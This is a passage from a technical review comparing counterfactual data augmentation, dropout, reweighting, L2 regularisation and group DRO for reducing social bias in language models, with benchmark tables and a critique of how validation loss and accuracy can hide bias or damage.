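| StereoSet, race | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| StereoSet, religion | 59.7 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
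| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 57.3 | 56.1 | 55.3 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 62.3 | 56.7 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 62.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| Perplexity | 4.47 | 4.10 | 4.20 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 37.4 |
| GLUE | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 73.2 |

These results are much less encouraging than Webster's. Most StereoSet scores changed by about 1.5 points or less, and several got worse. The tests also gave conflicting results. After CDA, BERT showed more gender bias on SEAT but less on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Meade and colleagues found that another method, Self-Debias, was the most reliable of the five they tested. It leaves the weights unchanged and lowers the probability of biased words as the model produces text.

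The StereoSet results for gender are clearer when averaged over three training runs. On BERT, dropout left the score almost unchanged (60.27, compared with 60.28 for the original model), while CDA lowered it to 59.45. The difference was clearest on RoBERTa, where CDA lowered the score from 66.3 to 64.0 and dropout lowered it only to 66.2. On GPT-2, both remedies made the score slightly worse, CDA more so than dropout.

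ALBERT had some of the largest apparent improvements. Its score on the race items of CrowS-Pairs went from 62.5 to 45.4 with CDA and 48.5 with dropout. But both remedies also cut its StereoSet language modelling score from 89.8 to about 77, so damage to the model may explain much of the change in bias. Webster and colleagues also used a dropout rate of 0.05 on a larger version of ALBERT and saw almost no loss on their tasks.

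### Whether the extra training explains the GPT-2 results

The extra training would explain why GPT-2's average scores across the six SEAT tests were almost the same after both remedies.

| SEAT test for gender | GPT-2 | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family, first test | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Career and family, second test | 0.003 | −0.034 | −0.040 |
| Mathematics and arts, first test | −0.023 | 0.898 | 0.866 |
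| Mathematics and arts, second test | 0.002 | 0.874 | 0.873 |
| Science and arts, first test | −0.224 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Science and arts, second test | −0.287 | 0.396 | 0.384 |

The two treated models' scores never differ by more than 0.032, although some moved by about 0.9 from the original model's. Swapping gendered words and dropping random signals would be unlikely to produce the same pattern independently across six tests.

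The results on the religion items of CrowS-Pairs also point to the extra training as a cause. CDA, which swapped religious terms, changed GPT-2's preference on a net 12 of the 105 pairs, while dropout, which uses no information about religion, changed a net 11. In the models treated for gender bias, the language modelling scores under the two remedies also differed by no more than 0.06 points on any of the four models, even on ALBERT, where both had fallen by more than 12 points.

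The study's appendix includes extra seeds and full results for all four models, but no control model that received only the extra training. Meade and colleagues suggest that extra training on Wikipedia may explain why BERT's perplexity improved, but they don't apply the same reasoning to GPT-2's bias scores.

Comparing CDA with dropout is fairer than comparing either with the original model, because both remedies used the same number of training steps on text from the same source. CDA did clearly better than dropout on gender bias in RoBERTa, better by a smaller margin in BERT, and worse in GPT-2.

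*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes the kind of control that Meade's study lacks. The researchers enlarged a corpus by about 59% using CDA, and separately by duplicating an equal number of random sentences, then pre-trained small language models on each version. Both additions reduced performance equally, and with longer training the CDA model nearly caught up with the original. But duplication reduced bias only slightly, whereas CDA prevented most of the increase in bias that usually occurs during training. Repeating the CDA runs with different seeds gave similar results.

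In that experiment, the swaps themselves caused most of the reduction in bias, and the extra text explained the loss in performance. This is consistent with the explanation for GPT-2, because the small models saw swapped sentences throughout pre-training, while GPT-2 had only 2,000 steps to change what it had already learned.

Viswanath and Zhang (2023) report in *FairPy* that SEAT effect sizes fell after treatment with dropout, which they note contradicts Meade's results. But they retrained the models on restaurant and business reviews with swapped gender terms, so they applied both remedies at once. In addition, their average effect size for the untreated GPT-2 was 1.15, about ten times Meade's figure, which suggests that the two studies calculated it differently. For these reasons, the disagreement is weak evidence about the effect of dropout.

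### The cost to grammar

CDA and dropout differed more in their effects on language tasks than on GPT-2's bias. Among the three masked models, dropout lowered the average GLUE score by 1.5 points for BERT, 2.1 for RoBERTa and 5.7 for ALBERT. CDA lowered it by 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 points respectively.

Dropout did much of its damage on CoLA, a test in which models judge whether sentences are grammatical. BERT's score fell from 55.9 to 49.8 with dropout and didn't change with CDA. RoBERTa's fell from 57.6 to 51.6 with dropout but rose to 59.4 with CDA. ALBERT's fell from 55.5 to 12.4 with dropout, but only to 53.1 with CDA. This fits Lengerich and colleagues' theory that dropout most weakens effects involving several inputs, since judging grammar usually means combining information from several words.

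GPT-2 didn't follow this pattern. Its CoLA score rose slightly with dropout and by 8.5 points with CDA, which accounts for most of its improvement on GLUE. But its perplexity on ordinary text, which GLUE doesn't measure, got worse. It rose by 17% with CDA and 24% with dropout, even though the text for both the extra training and this test came from Wikipedia.

Meade and colleagues conclude that debiasing has little effect on performance after fine-tuning, perhaps because models relearn what they need for the task. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) argues instead that researchers underestimate the effect. That study applied CDA and dropout during fine-tuning on the task itself, so the models had no later round of ordinary fine-tuning to recover in.

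### Maltese and other languages

*From Measurement to Mitigation* compared the remedies on BERTu, a model trained only on Maltese, and mBERTu, a multilingual BERT with extra training on Maltese. It also tested an English BERT and a multilingual BERT in English. The Maltese data contained 411,000 sentences before CDA added the swapped copies. For dropout, the researchers used only the original sentences. The best dropout rates for Maltese were those Webster and colleagues had chosen for BERT.

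| Model | CrowS-Pairs, original | CrowS-Pairs, CDA | CrowS-Pairs, dropout | SEAT, original | SEAT, CDA | SEAT, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 60.5 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 0.620 | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Multilingual BERT | 52.5 | 50.7 | 46.9 | 1.030 | 0.563 | 0.314 |
| BERTu | 55.4 | 49.2 | 53.9 | 0.530 | 0.460 | 0.737 |
| mBERTu | 51.2 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 0.540 | 0.462 | 0.345 |

The researchers concluded that CDA worked best for Maltese. On BERTu it did better than dropout on both tests, but on mBERTu dropout came closer to the ideal on both. They also treated every fall in a CrowS-Pairs score as an improvement, even when the score ended up below the neutral value of 50. Dropout moved multilingual BERT from 2.5 points above neutral to 3.1 below it, which isn't a reduction in bias. They write that CDA lowered both scores for the English models, but the SEAT score of English BERT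 rose from 0.620 to 0.752.

That rise agrees with Meade's result for CDA on the same model (0.722). For dropout, the score fell to 0.538 here but rose to 0.765 in Meade's study. A single SEAT result is therefore weak evidence of whether dropout reduces bias.

CDA also produced ungrammatical sentences in Maltese, because verbs and adjectives change with gender and the method swapped only the words on its list. In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors. The study didn't measure language modelling or performance on any task, so the effect of these errors on the models is unknown. CrowS-Pairs covers nine kinds of bias, and the description suggests that the reported scores include all of them. If so, it is surprising that swapping gender terms moved BERTu's score by more than six points. The extra training may again be part of the explanation, but the study had no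 model with the extra training alone to test this.

Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, asked whether debiasing a model in English would also reduce its bias in other languages. They used English Wikipedia to apply both remedies to the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, and tested it on translated CrowS-Pairs sentences about gender, race, nationality and religion.

| Language tested | Fall in bias with CDA | Fall in bias with dropout |
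|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7% | 9.6% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Russian | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| Thai | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Indonesian | 5.1% | 5.1% |

CDA had a small advantage in English, which makes sense because the swapped words were English. In Thai and Indonesian, the remedies did about equally well. Zhou and Lu got larger reductions, of 22% to 38%, with SentDebias, which removes a gender or other group direction from a model's vectors.

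Zhou and Lu's bias score divides the difference between two sentences' log probabilities by the average size of those log probabilities. If a model becomes worse at predicting everything, the average size grows and the score can fall even if the difference stays the same. Zhou and Lu didn't measure language modelling after applying the remedies or control for the extra training, so the smaller reductions in the score are hard to attribute to less bias.

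### Generative models

Evidence comparing the two remedies on generative models comes mainly from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Zhou and Lu measured bias in Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, but they applied the remedies only to XLM-RoBERTa. Parihar and colleagues tested CDA, but not dropout, on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They found that CDA lowered the model's StereoSet score during roughly the first 25 passes through the data, after which the score levelled off.

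Even on GPT-2, the evidence for CDA is inconsistent. After CDA, the model's StereoSet score for gender fell from 63.2 to 57.3 in Parihar's study but rose from 62.7 to 64.0 in Meade's. Parihar and colleagues trained on news commentary for dozens of passes, and the model lost about 8 points on language modelling, compared with less than 1 point in Meade's study. The longer training may have reduced bias more but also done more harm to language modelling. The two studies also reported very different language modelling scores for the untreated GPT-2 (77.5 and 91.0) on what should be the same test, so their procedures must have differed in other ways.

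Newer papers often include these remedies only as baselines for their own methods. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* lists both among its baselines and covers Llama 2 7B, while *BiasEdit* (2025) uses all of Meade's five methods except dropout. Such baselines aren't always independent evidence. In *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), several scores for BERT with dropout match Meade's to two decimal places, which suggests that the researchers reused the earlier results or the same trained model.

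### The results side by side

The table gives one or two measures from each study that reported separate results for the two remedies. The scores are not comparable between studies. The ideal score is 50 for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and zero for the other bias measures.

| Study | Model | Remedy | Change in bias | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chung | KcBERT | Balancing | Gender score 0.44 to 0.30 | Not reported |
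| Lee and Chung | KcBERT | Dropout and L2 | Ethnic score 0.1175 to 0.0395, race score 0.14 to 0.52, both probably relative to the model before fine-tuning | Validation loss 1.728 to 1.7013 |
| Webster and colleagues | BERT Large | CDA | Pronoun correlation 0.37 to 0.25 | Pronoun performance 0.93 to 0.92 |
| Webster and colleagues | BERT Large | Dropout | Pronoun correlation 0.37 to 0.10 | Pronoun performance 0.93 to 0.88 |
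| Webster and colleagues | ALBERT Large | CDA | Pronoun correlation 0.50 to 0.12 | Pronoun performance 0.92 to 0.91 |
| Webster and colleagues | ALBERT Large | Dropout | Pronoun correlation 0.50 to 0.21 | Pronoun performance 0.92 to 0.91 |
| Meade and colleagues | BERT | CDA | StereoSet gender score 60.3 to 59.6 | GLUE 77.7 to 77.5 |
| Meade and colleagues | BERT | Dropout | StereoSet gender score 60.3 to 60.7 | GLUE 77.7 to 76.3 |
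| Meade and colleagues | GPT-2 | CDA | StereoSet gender score 62.7 to 64.0 | Perplexity 30.2 to 35.3 |
| Meade and colleagues | GPT-2 | Dropout | StereoSet gender score 62.7 to 63.4 | Perplexity 30.2 to 37.4 |
| *From Measurement to Mitigation* | BERTu | CDA | CrowS-Pairs 55.4 to 49.2, SEAT 0.530 to 0.460 | Not measured |
| *From Measurement to Mitigation* | BERTu | Dropout | CrowS-Pairs 55.4 to 53.9, SEAT 0.530 to 0.737 | Not measured |
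| Zhou and Lu | XLM-RoBERTa | CDA | English bias score down 12.7% | Not measured |
| Zhou and Lu | XLM-RoBERTa | Dropout | English bias score down 9.6% | Not measured |

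## Whether validation loss shows the cost

Lee and Chung judged the effect of regularisation partly by validation loss, and Meade and colleagues reported perplexity. Both figures depend on the average loss over every predicted word, and the held-out text usually has the same skew as the training text. A low validation loss therefore doesn't show that bias has fallen or that the model has kept everything it had learned.

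### What removing the skew does to the loss

Consider the Korean word counts again, where 67.7% of the group terms were for women and the rest for men. Held-out comments from the same source should have roughly the same proportions. A model that reproduces the skew has an average loss on each group term of

$$-0.677\ln 0.677 - 0.323\ln 0.323 = 0.629.$$

Loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model that gives the two words equal probability has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Removing the skew therefore raises the loss by 0.064 per group term, while halving the skew raises it by only 0.017, because the loss changes slowly near its minimum.

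Loss and bias can fall together if the model starts out more skewed than the text. A model that gave "woman" a probability of 80% would have a loss of 0.671, and lowering that probability to the text's 67.7% would reduce both loss and bias. Reducing bias any further would raise the loss again.

In practice, these changes are almost invisible. If one scored word in a thousand is a group term, removing the skew raises the average loss by about 0.00006. The Korean data had 415 group terms in about 40,000 texts, which is close to that proportion if the texts averaged ten words.

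Ordinary variation between training runs is far larger than a difference of 0.000064. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 among five models with 300 million parameters that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. At that level of variation, a developer would need about 130,000 runs of each version for that difference to reach two standard errors. For a model with 124 million parameters, the ratios in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) imply that the training losses of two such runs typically differ by 0.011 to 0.016. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same model probably vary less, but they would have to vary over a hundred times less for a difference of 0.000064 to be noticeable.

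Real damage is also hard to see in the validation loss. If a remedy halves the probability of the correct word at one position in a thousand, the average loss rises by 0.0007, which is less than a tenth of that standard deviation.

Lee and Chung recorded a fall of 0.027 in validation loss with dropout and L2. This is about 400 times as large as the effect of removing the skew, and in the opposite direction. If the fall is real, it is evidence of less overfitting.

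Accuracy is a poor guide to bias too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared language models that differed only in their random seeds. The rank correlation between accuracy and gendered correlation was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. When Webster and colleagues tested four sizes of BERT, pronoun performance rose steadily from 0.88 to 0.93, while the gendered correlations were 0.28, 0.28, 0.43 and 0.37.

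### Balancing the validation text by mistake

Balancing a dataset before splitting it also changes the validation text. The table gives the loss per group term for a model that reproduces the Korean skew and for one with no skew.

| Model's probability of "woman" | Loss on original text | Loss on balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.677 | 0.629 | 0.760 |
| 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When the developer tests both models on the balanced text, the balanced model's loss is 0.067 lower. If the developer instead tests each model on its own version of the text, the balanced model seems worse, with a loss of 0.693 against 0.629. This is because group terms are harder to predict in the balanced text, where no model could score below 0.693.

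Other edits can lower validation loss without improving the model. If the developer replaces every group term with "person", the loss on those words can fall almost to zero. With CDA, a validation sentence may have its swapped copy in the training set, so the model has already trained on nearly every word of it. Splitting the data before augmenting it prevents this overlap.

The choice of test data can reverse a conclusion about accuracy as well. In the digit experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, joint balancing lowered accuracy on images similar to the training data but raised it on images without the misleading correlation.

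### Which validation sets to keep

It is best to set aside the held-out text before editing anything and to test every model on the same three sets. The first is the original text, which shows overfitting and any large general loss of ability. The second is a jointly balanced version, which shows whether a model still benefits from the skew. Swapping produces some unnatural sentences, so on this set only the differences between models are meaningful.

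The third set contains only sentences with group terms. The developer should report its results for each group, and separate the loss on the group terms from the loss on the other words. On the group terms, removing the Korean skew changes the loss by the full 0.064 instead of 0.00006. The set needs at least about 120 group terms to distinguish a difference of 0.064 from chance, and more to allow for variation between runs. Lee and Chung's validation tenth would have contained only about 41.

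Even this set can't replace a measure of bias, because the loss on "she" rises both if a model stops associating nurses with women and if it stops predicting "she" after "my mother".

### Benchmarks with few affected examples

In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki argue that benchmarks similarly understate how much debiasing lowers performance, because few of their examples mention women or occupations. They applied CDA or higher dropout while fine-tuning BERT on the nine GLUE tasks, which range from judging grammar (CoLA) to recognising duplicate questions (QQP). They then separately scored the examples containing female, male and occupational words. The table gives changes in performance, in points, from ordinary fine-tuning.

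| Task | Examples | With female words | CDA, all | CDA, female words | Dropout, all | Dropout, female words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | 174 | −1.36 | −3.42 | +0.42 | −0.14 |
| MNLI | 9,832 | 3,467 | −0.55 | −0.90 | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| MRPC | 408 | 101 | −0.96 | −1.28 | −0.82 | −1.12 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 2,149 | −1.13 | −1.42 | −1.01 | −1.11 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 7,415 | −0.21 | −0.69 | +0.53 | +0.13 |
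| RTE | 277 | 113 | −1.16 | −1.21 | −1.01 | −1.24 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 187 | −0.11 | −0.81 | +0.45 | +0.20 |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 513 | −1.01 | −1.95 | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| WNLI | 71 | 27 | −2.82 | −3.07 | −2.01 | −2.21 |

On every task, both remedies did worse on examples with female words than on the full set. CDA lost an average of 1.0 points overall and 1.6 points on those examples, while dropout lost 0.3 and 0.6. On examples with occupational words, CDA lost an average of 1.1 points and dropout lost 0.6. A few results on the male and occupational examples were exceptions, mainly on RTE and WNLI.

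CDA harmed performance more than dropout here, whereas Meade and colleagues found the opposite for BERT. Applying CDA to the task data itself may explain the difference. Kaneko and colleagues attribute the harm to swaps that ignore context and so remove useful information. They also varied the share of swapped examples from zero to one on the three largest tasks. As the share increased, the loss rose on examples with female, male and occupational words, but it fluctuated on the full sets of QQP and MNLI.

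The figures should be treated with caution. Only six WNLI examples contain an occupational word, so one changed answer would shift accuracy on them by 16.7 points, yet the reported change with CDA is 2.71. A change that small would require averaging over several runs, which the paper doesn't describe. The paper also reports male words in 98% of QNLI examples, which is hard to believe unless the search for "he" also matched "the". If so, "her" would have matched "there", and many of the "female" examples wouldn't mention women. The argument about dilution is still sound, but the size of the hidden drop in performance is uncertain.

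### Whether debiasing has to damage a model

When a model that matches a skewed text becomes less biased, its loss on more of the same text must rise somewhat. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance* that the model need not lose other abilities as well.

They divide a biased prediction into two parts. Let $x$ be the vector that represents an occupation in the model's first layer, $k$ the later layers, and $Y$ the predicted gender. Write $x_0$ and $k_0$ for unbiased versions. Then

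$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x,k] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_0,k_0] = \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x,k] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_0,k]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_0,k] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_0,k_0]\big).$$

Correcting the occupation's vector removes the first part without changing the later layers, so the researchers expect the model's other abilities to survive. But the equation only adds and subtracts the same term. It doesn't prove that changing the vector is harmless, since the vector also carries other information about the occupation.

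To test the idea, Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 write 500 neutral sentence openings for each occupation. They then adjusted the occupation's vector to make "he" and "she" equally likely after these openings, with a penalty for moving the vector far from its original value.

| GPT-2 size | StereoSet stereotype score | Perplexity | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55.8 to 49.0 | 25.2 to 26.3 | 73.0 to 73.1 |
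| Medium | 53.7 to 46.3 | 18.5 to 36.9 | 76.9 to 76.8 |
| Large | 52.1 to 50.0 | 16.4 to 16.5 | 78.5 to 78.7 |
| Extra large | 55.1 to 51.0 | 14.8 to 15.0 | Not reported |

The results for three of the four model sizes support the claim that the damage can be small. On the medium model, however, perplexity doubled, and the stereotype score ended as far below 50 as it had been above it. The GLUE average barely showed the damage, perhaps because fine-tuning on each task repaired it. The StereoSet language modelling score didn't change at any size, but the values suggest that it was calculated from only 57 examples. The comparison with other methods isn't informative either, because one of them had a perplexity of about $10^{46}$ on the small model, whereas guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would give about 50,000.

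Perplexity can even improve while a model loses knowledge. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) edited some layers of Llama 2 13B to reduce gender stereotypes. They measured how strongly the choice between "he" and "she" depended on a word's stereotypical gender (as in "nurse") and on its factual gender (as in "king").

| Llama 2 13B | Influence of stereotype | Influence of factual gender | Perplexity |
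|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 19.68 |
| Edited | 0.099 | 0.160 | 18.94 |
| Edited to keep factual gender | 0.119 | 0.206 | 19.90 |

The first edit halved the influence of factual gender, yet perplexity improved. A developer choosing by perplexity would have picked the model that had lost the most useful information about gender. The edit designed to protect factual gender still reduced its influence by about a third.

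### The cost for instruction-tuned models

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training chat models to be less biased. One, similar to one-sided CDA, was ordinary fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical answers from StereoSet. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the models to prefer those answers to stereotypical ones. The task-vector method trained a model to be biased, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. Safe RLHF used reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

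The table below shows changes in percentage points, averaged from the published results for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first two columns give the share of unbiased answers. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and COPA tests reasoning about causes.

| Method | Multiple-choice bias questions | Conversations | BoolQ | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −2.0 | +4.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
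| DPO | +4.2 | +5.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Task vector | +24.8 | +5.6 | −14.9 | −24.0 |
| Safe RLHF | −13.7 | −9.4 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO barely damaged the model, but they changed bias only modestly. The task-vector method had by far the largest effect on the multiple-choice questions, but it damaged the model severely. Some of its apparent success may come from that damage, because "cannot be determined" counts as an unbiased answer even when a damaged model gives it. In conversations, the method reduced bias hardly more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

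Liu and colleagues got a better trade-off with bias unlearning, which trains a model to forget stereotypes while penalising changes to its predictions on unrelated text. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the StereoSet score fell from 66.0 to 48.4, while a rating of general conversation fell only from 7.83 to 7.68 out of 10. On the base version of Llama 3, the editing method BiasEdit cut the language modelling score by 26 points. CDA raised that score by 4.3 points, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overfitting to StereoSet, so a higher performance score doesn't necessarily mean the model has improved.

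Performance also depends on how a method intervenes. *BiasGym* (2025) reports no drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after adjusting a model's internal signals, but an average drop of about 3% after disabling some of its attention components. In *Self-Debias* (2026), an external filter lowered the score on one fairness test from 67.1 to 54.5, while a model trained to correct its own answers raised its score on arithmetic problems from 87.6 to 89.5.

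Reducing one kind of bias sometimes increases another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models, including some without instruction tuning. They targeted one kind of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four. StereoSet's combined score for bias and language modelling improved significantly on the targeted kind in 20.6% of cases, and worsened significantly on the others in 31.5%. The methods were prompts, edits and adjustments to internal signals, so these rates may not apply to balancing or dropout.

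Ordinary fairness tests can also miss a loss of factual knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two such tests, but rarely above 0.75 on questions that required recognising relevant differences between groups. Prompts that asked for unbiased answers usually made three of the larger models worse at those questions. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when asked to be unbiased.

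## Balancing and regularising together

A developer can balance the fine-tuning data and regularise the training in the same run. The two methods affect each other, so combining them can work much better than either one alone, or worse than balancing alone. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which helps explain how the methods interact but doesn't show how much they reduce social bias in text.

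### Why loss weights can lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the loss weights used in reweighting can stop mattering once a network fits its training data. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 images of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times as much weight as the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs early in training, but made no clear difference after 1,000 passes through the data.

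To see why, let $m$ be the log-odds that a classifier gives to an example's correct label, and let $w$ be the example's loss weight. Once $m$ is well above zero, the weighted loss is

$$w\ln(1 + e^{-m}) \approx w\,e^{-m}.$$

When a network classifies every training example correctly, enlarging its parameters is enough to lower the loss further, because this multiplies all the log-odds by roughly the same factor. The loss then shrinks exponentially, while $w$ stays constant.

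In the invented dataset of 300 comments, the weights that repaired both skews were 2.5 for a hostile comment about men and 0.625 for one about women. If the model gives the correct label log-odds of 3 for one of these hostile comments about men and 2 for one about women, the comment about men contributes about 1.5 times as much to the loss. If the parameters grow until the log-odds are 30 and 20, it contributes only about 1/5,500 as much. The comment about women then has far more influence on training, despite its smaller weight, because it is closer to the boundary between the two labels.

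After long training, a few examples near the decision boundary determine where it lies, whatever their loss weights. Deleting examples can still move the boundary, because it can remove some of those near it. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the network favoured the other class even after long training, and loss weights chosen to offset the imbalance didn't correct that preference.

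An L2 penalty restored some of the effect of the loss weights because it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 did not restore the effect, which fits Wager and colleagues' approximation, where the penalty from dropout almost disappears once a model is confident. Byrd and Lipton point out that when developers rely on L2, the strength of the penalty determines how much the loss weights matter. A developer who gives one group's comments four times the weight therefore can't tell from that number how strongly the model will respond.

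### Whether short fine-tuning avoids the problem

Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT on a paraphrase task, in which the model predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing. They gave the two labels different loss weights and measured the share of test pairs the model classified as paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, this share took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so they may well stop while the loss weights still have an effect.

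This is only partly reassuring. The researchers used plain gradient descent without weight decay, whereas most developers use AdamW, which may reach the same point earlier or later in training. They also tested L2 and dropout only on images and artificial data, so the experiment doesn't show that an L2 penalty would keep the loss weights effective in BERT. Ordinary weight decay also has little effect in a short fine-tuning run, so stopping early probably helps more.

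Xu and colleagues later explained the fading mathematically. They proved that when a linear classifier can separate the two labels perfectly, loss weights change how quickly it approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. Their bound on the remaining distance is proportional to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves this bound, which may help explain why the effect can fade so slowly. Loss weights have a lasting influence on examples that a linear classifier can't separate.

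Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks when the L2 penalty is extremely weak. Their proof excludes networks that add constant offsets to their signals, as BERT does, so it applies to BERT only as an analogy. They agree that early stopping or a strong L2 penalty can preserve the effect of loss weights, but warn that this may not improve predictions on new data.

A different loss function could solve the problem more directly. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) examines a loss that falls as a power of $m$ instead of exponentially. If the loss were $w/m$, the comment about men would contribute about 2.7 times as much as the comment about women, whether the log-odds were 3 and 2 or 30 and 20. The paper reports that loss weights worked significantly better with this kind of loss than with cross-entropy, although the tests used images.

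*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) reports a small replication, again with networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs. The effect of the loss weights faded after about 230 passes. An L2 penalty restored some of it, but dropout did not. L2 helped only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one animal was up to 16 times as common as the other, the loss weights failed to correct the imbalance even with L2.

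If that result holds more widely, L2 fails when a developer would most want to use loss weights. However, Vo tried only one penalty strength with three random seeds, and suspects that differences in the total amount of training data affected the result.

### Why a strong L2 penalty can sacrifice a small group

Under ordinary training, a strong penalty can also do serious harm. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* using Waterbirds, a set of photographs that a classifier must sort into water birds and land birds. The researchers pasted most birds onto a matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land.

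They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all examples, with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises

$$\max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L_i.$$

Here $g$ is a combination of label and attribute, such as water birds on land, and $n_g$ is its number of examples. In practice, group DRO gives each combination a loss weight and raises that weight while the combination's loss is high, so it is a kind of reweighting in which the weights change during training.

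The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data. The celebrity task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the photographs. MultiNLI is a text task in which BERT decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction.

| Data | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
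| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity photographs | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Celebrity photographs | Strong L2 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Celebrity photographs | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (BERT) | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI (BERT) | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, the strong L2 penalty, 10,000 times the usual value, lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% with ordinary training but raised it from 76.9% to 84.6% with group DRO. Average accuracy with ordinary training fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, which largely hid the drop for the worst group.

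A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on all 56 water birds on land. With standard regularisation, the network could memorise such exceptions and fitted every training image. Under the strong penalty, it could no longer do this. The 56 images account for only 1.2% of the average loss, so ordinary training used the network's limited capacity to fit the other images. Worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training data. This matches the one-weight model, in which an L2 penalty shrinks rare associations most.

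Group DRO prevents this trade, because a high loss on the 56 images raises the whole objective. The network has to learn about the birds, and its worst-group accuracy on the training data was 97.5%. Group DRO helped less without strong regularisation, since a network that fits every training example already has almost no loss in any combination.

On BERT, a stronger L2 penalty left worst-group accuracy about the same or lowered it. Early stopping alone raised worst-group accuracy by 0.3 points and group DRO alone by 0.7, but using both raised it by 12.0 points, to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.4%. Regularisation can therefore be very useful in text classification if the training objective also prioritises the worst group.

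The model may still overfit small combinations more than large ones. On Waterbirds with group DRO and strong L2, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest combination, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each combination's loss, so that training would put more weight on small combinations. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 land birds on land. The best version raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

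Fixed balancing was less reliable. The researchers also trained networks on examples drawn equally often from every combination, and tuned the L2 penalty and stopping time for each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, it was 64.8% with equal sampling, slightly below the 66.4% with ordinary training. Equal sampling seemed to favour the rarest combination at the expense of the others.

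### Simple balancing against more complex methods

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether methods such as group DRO were worth the trouble by comparing them with deletion and balanced sampling. They tried 50 settings for each method and ran each setting five times.

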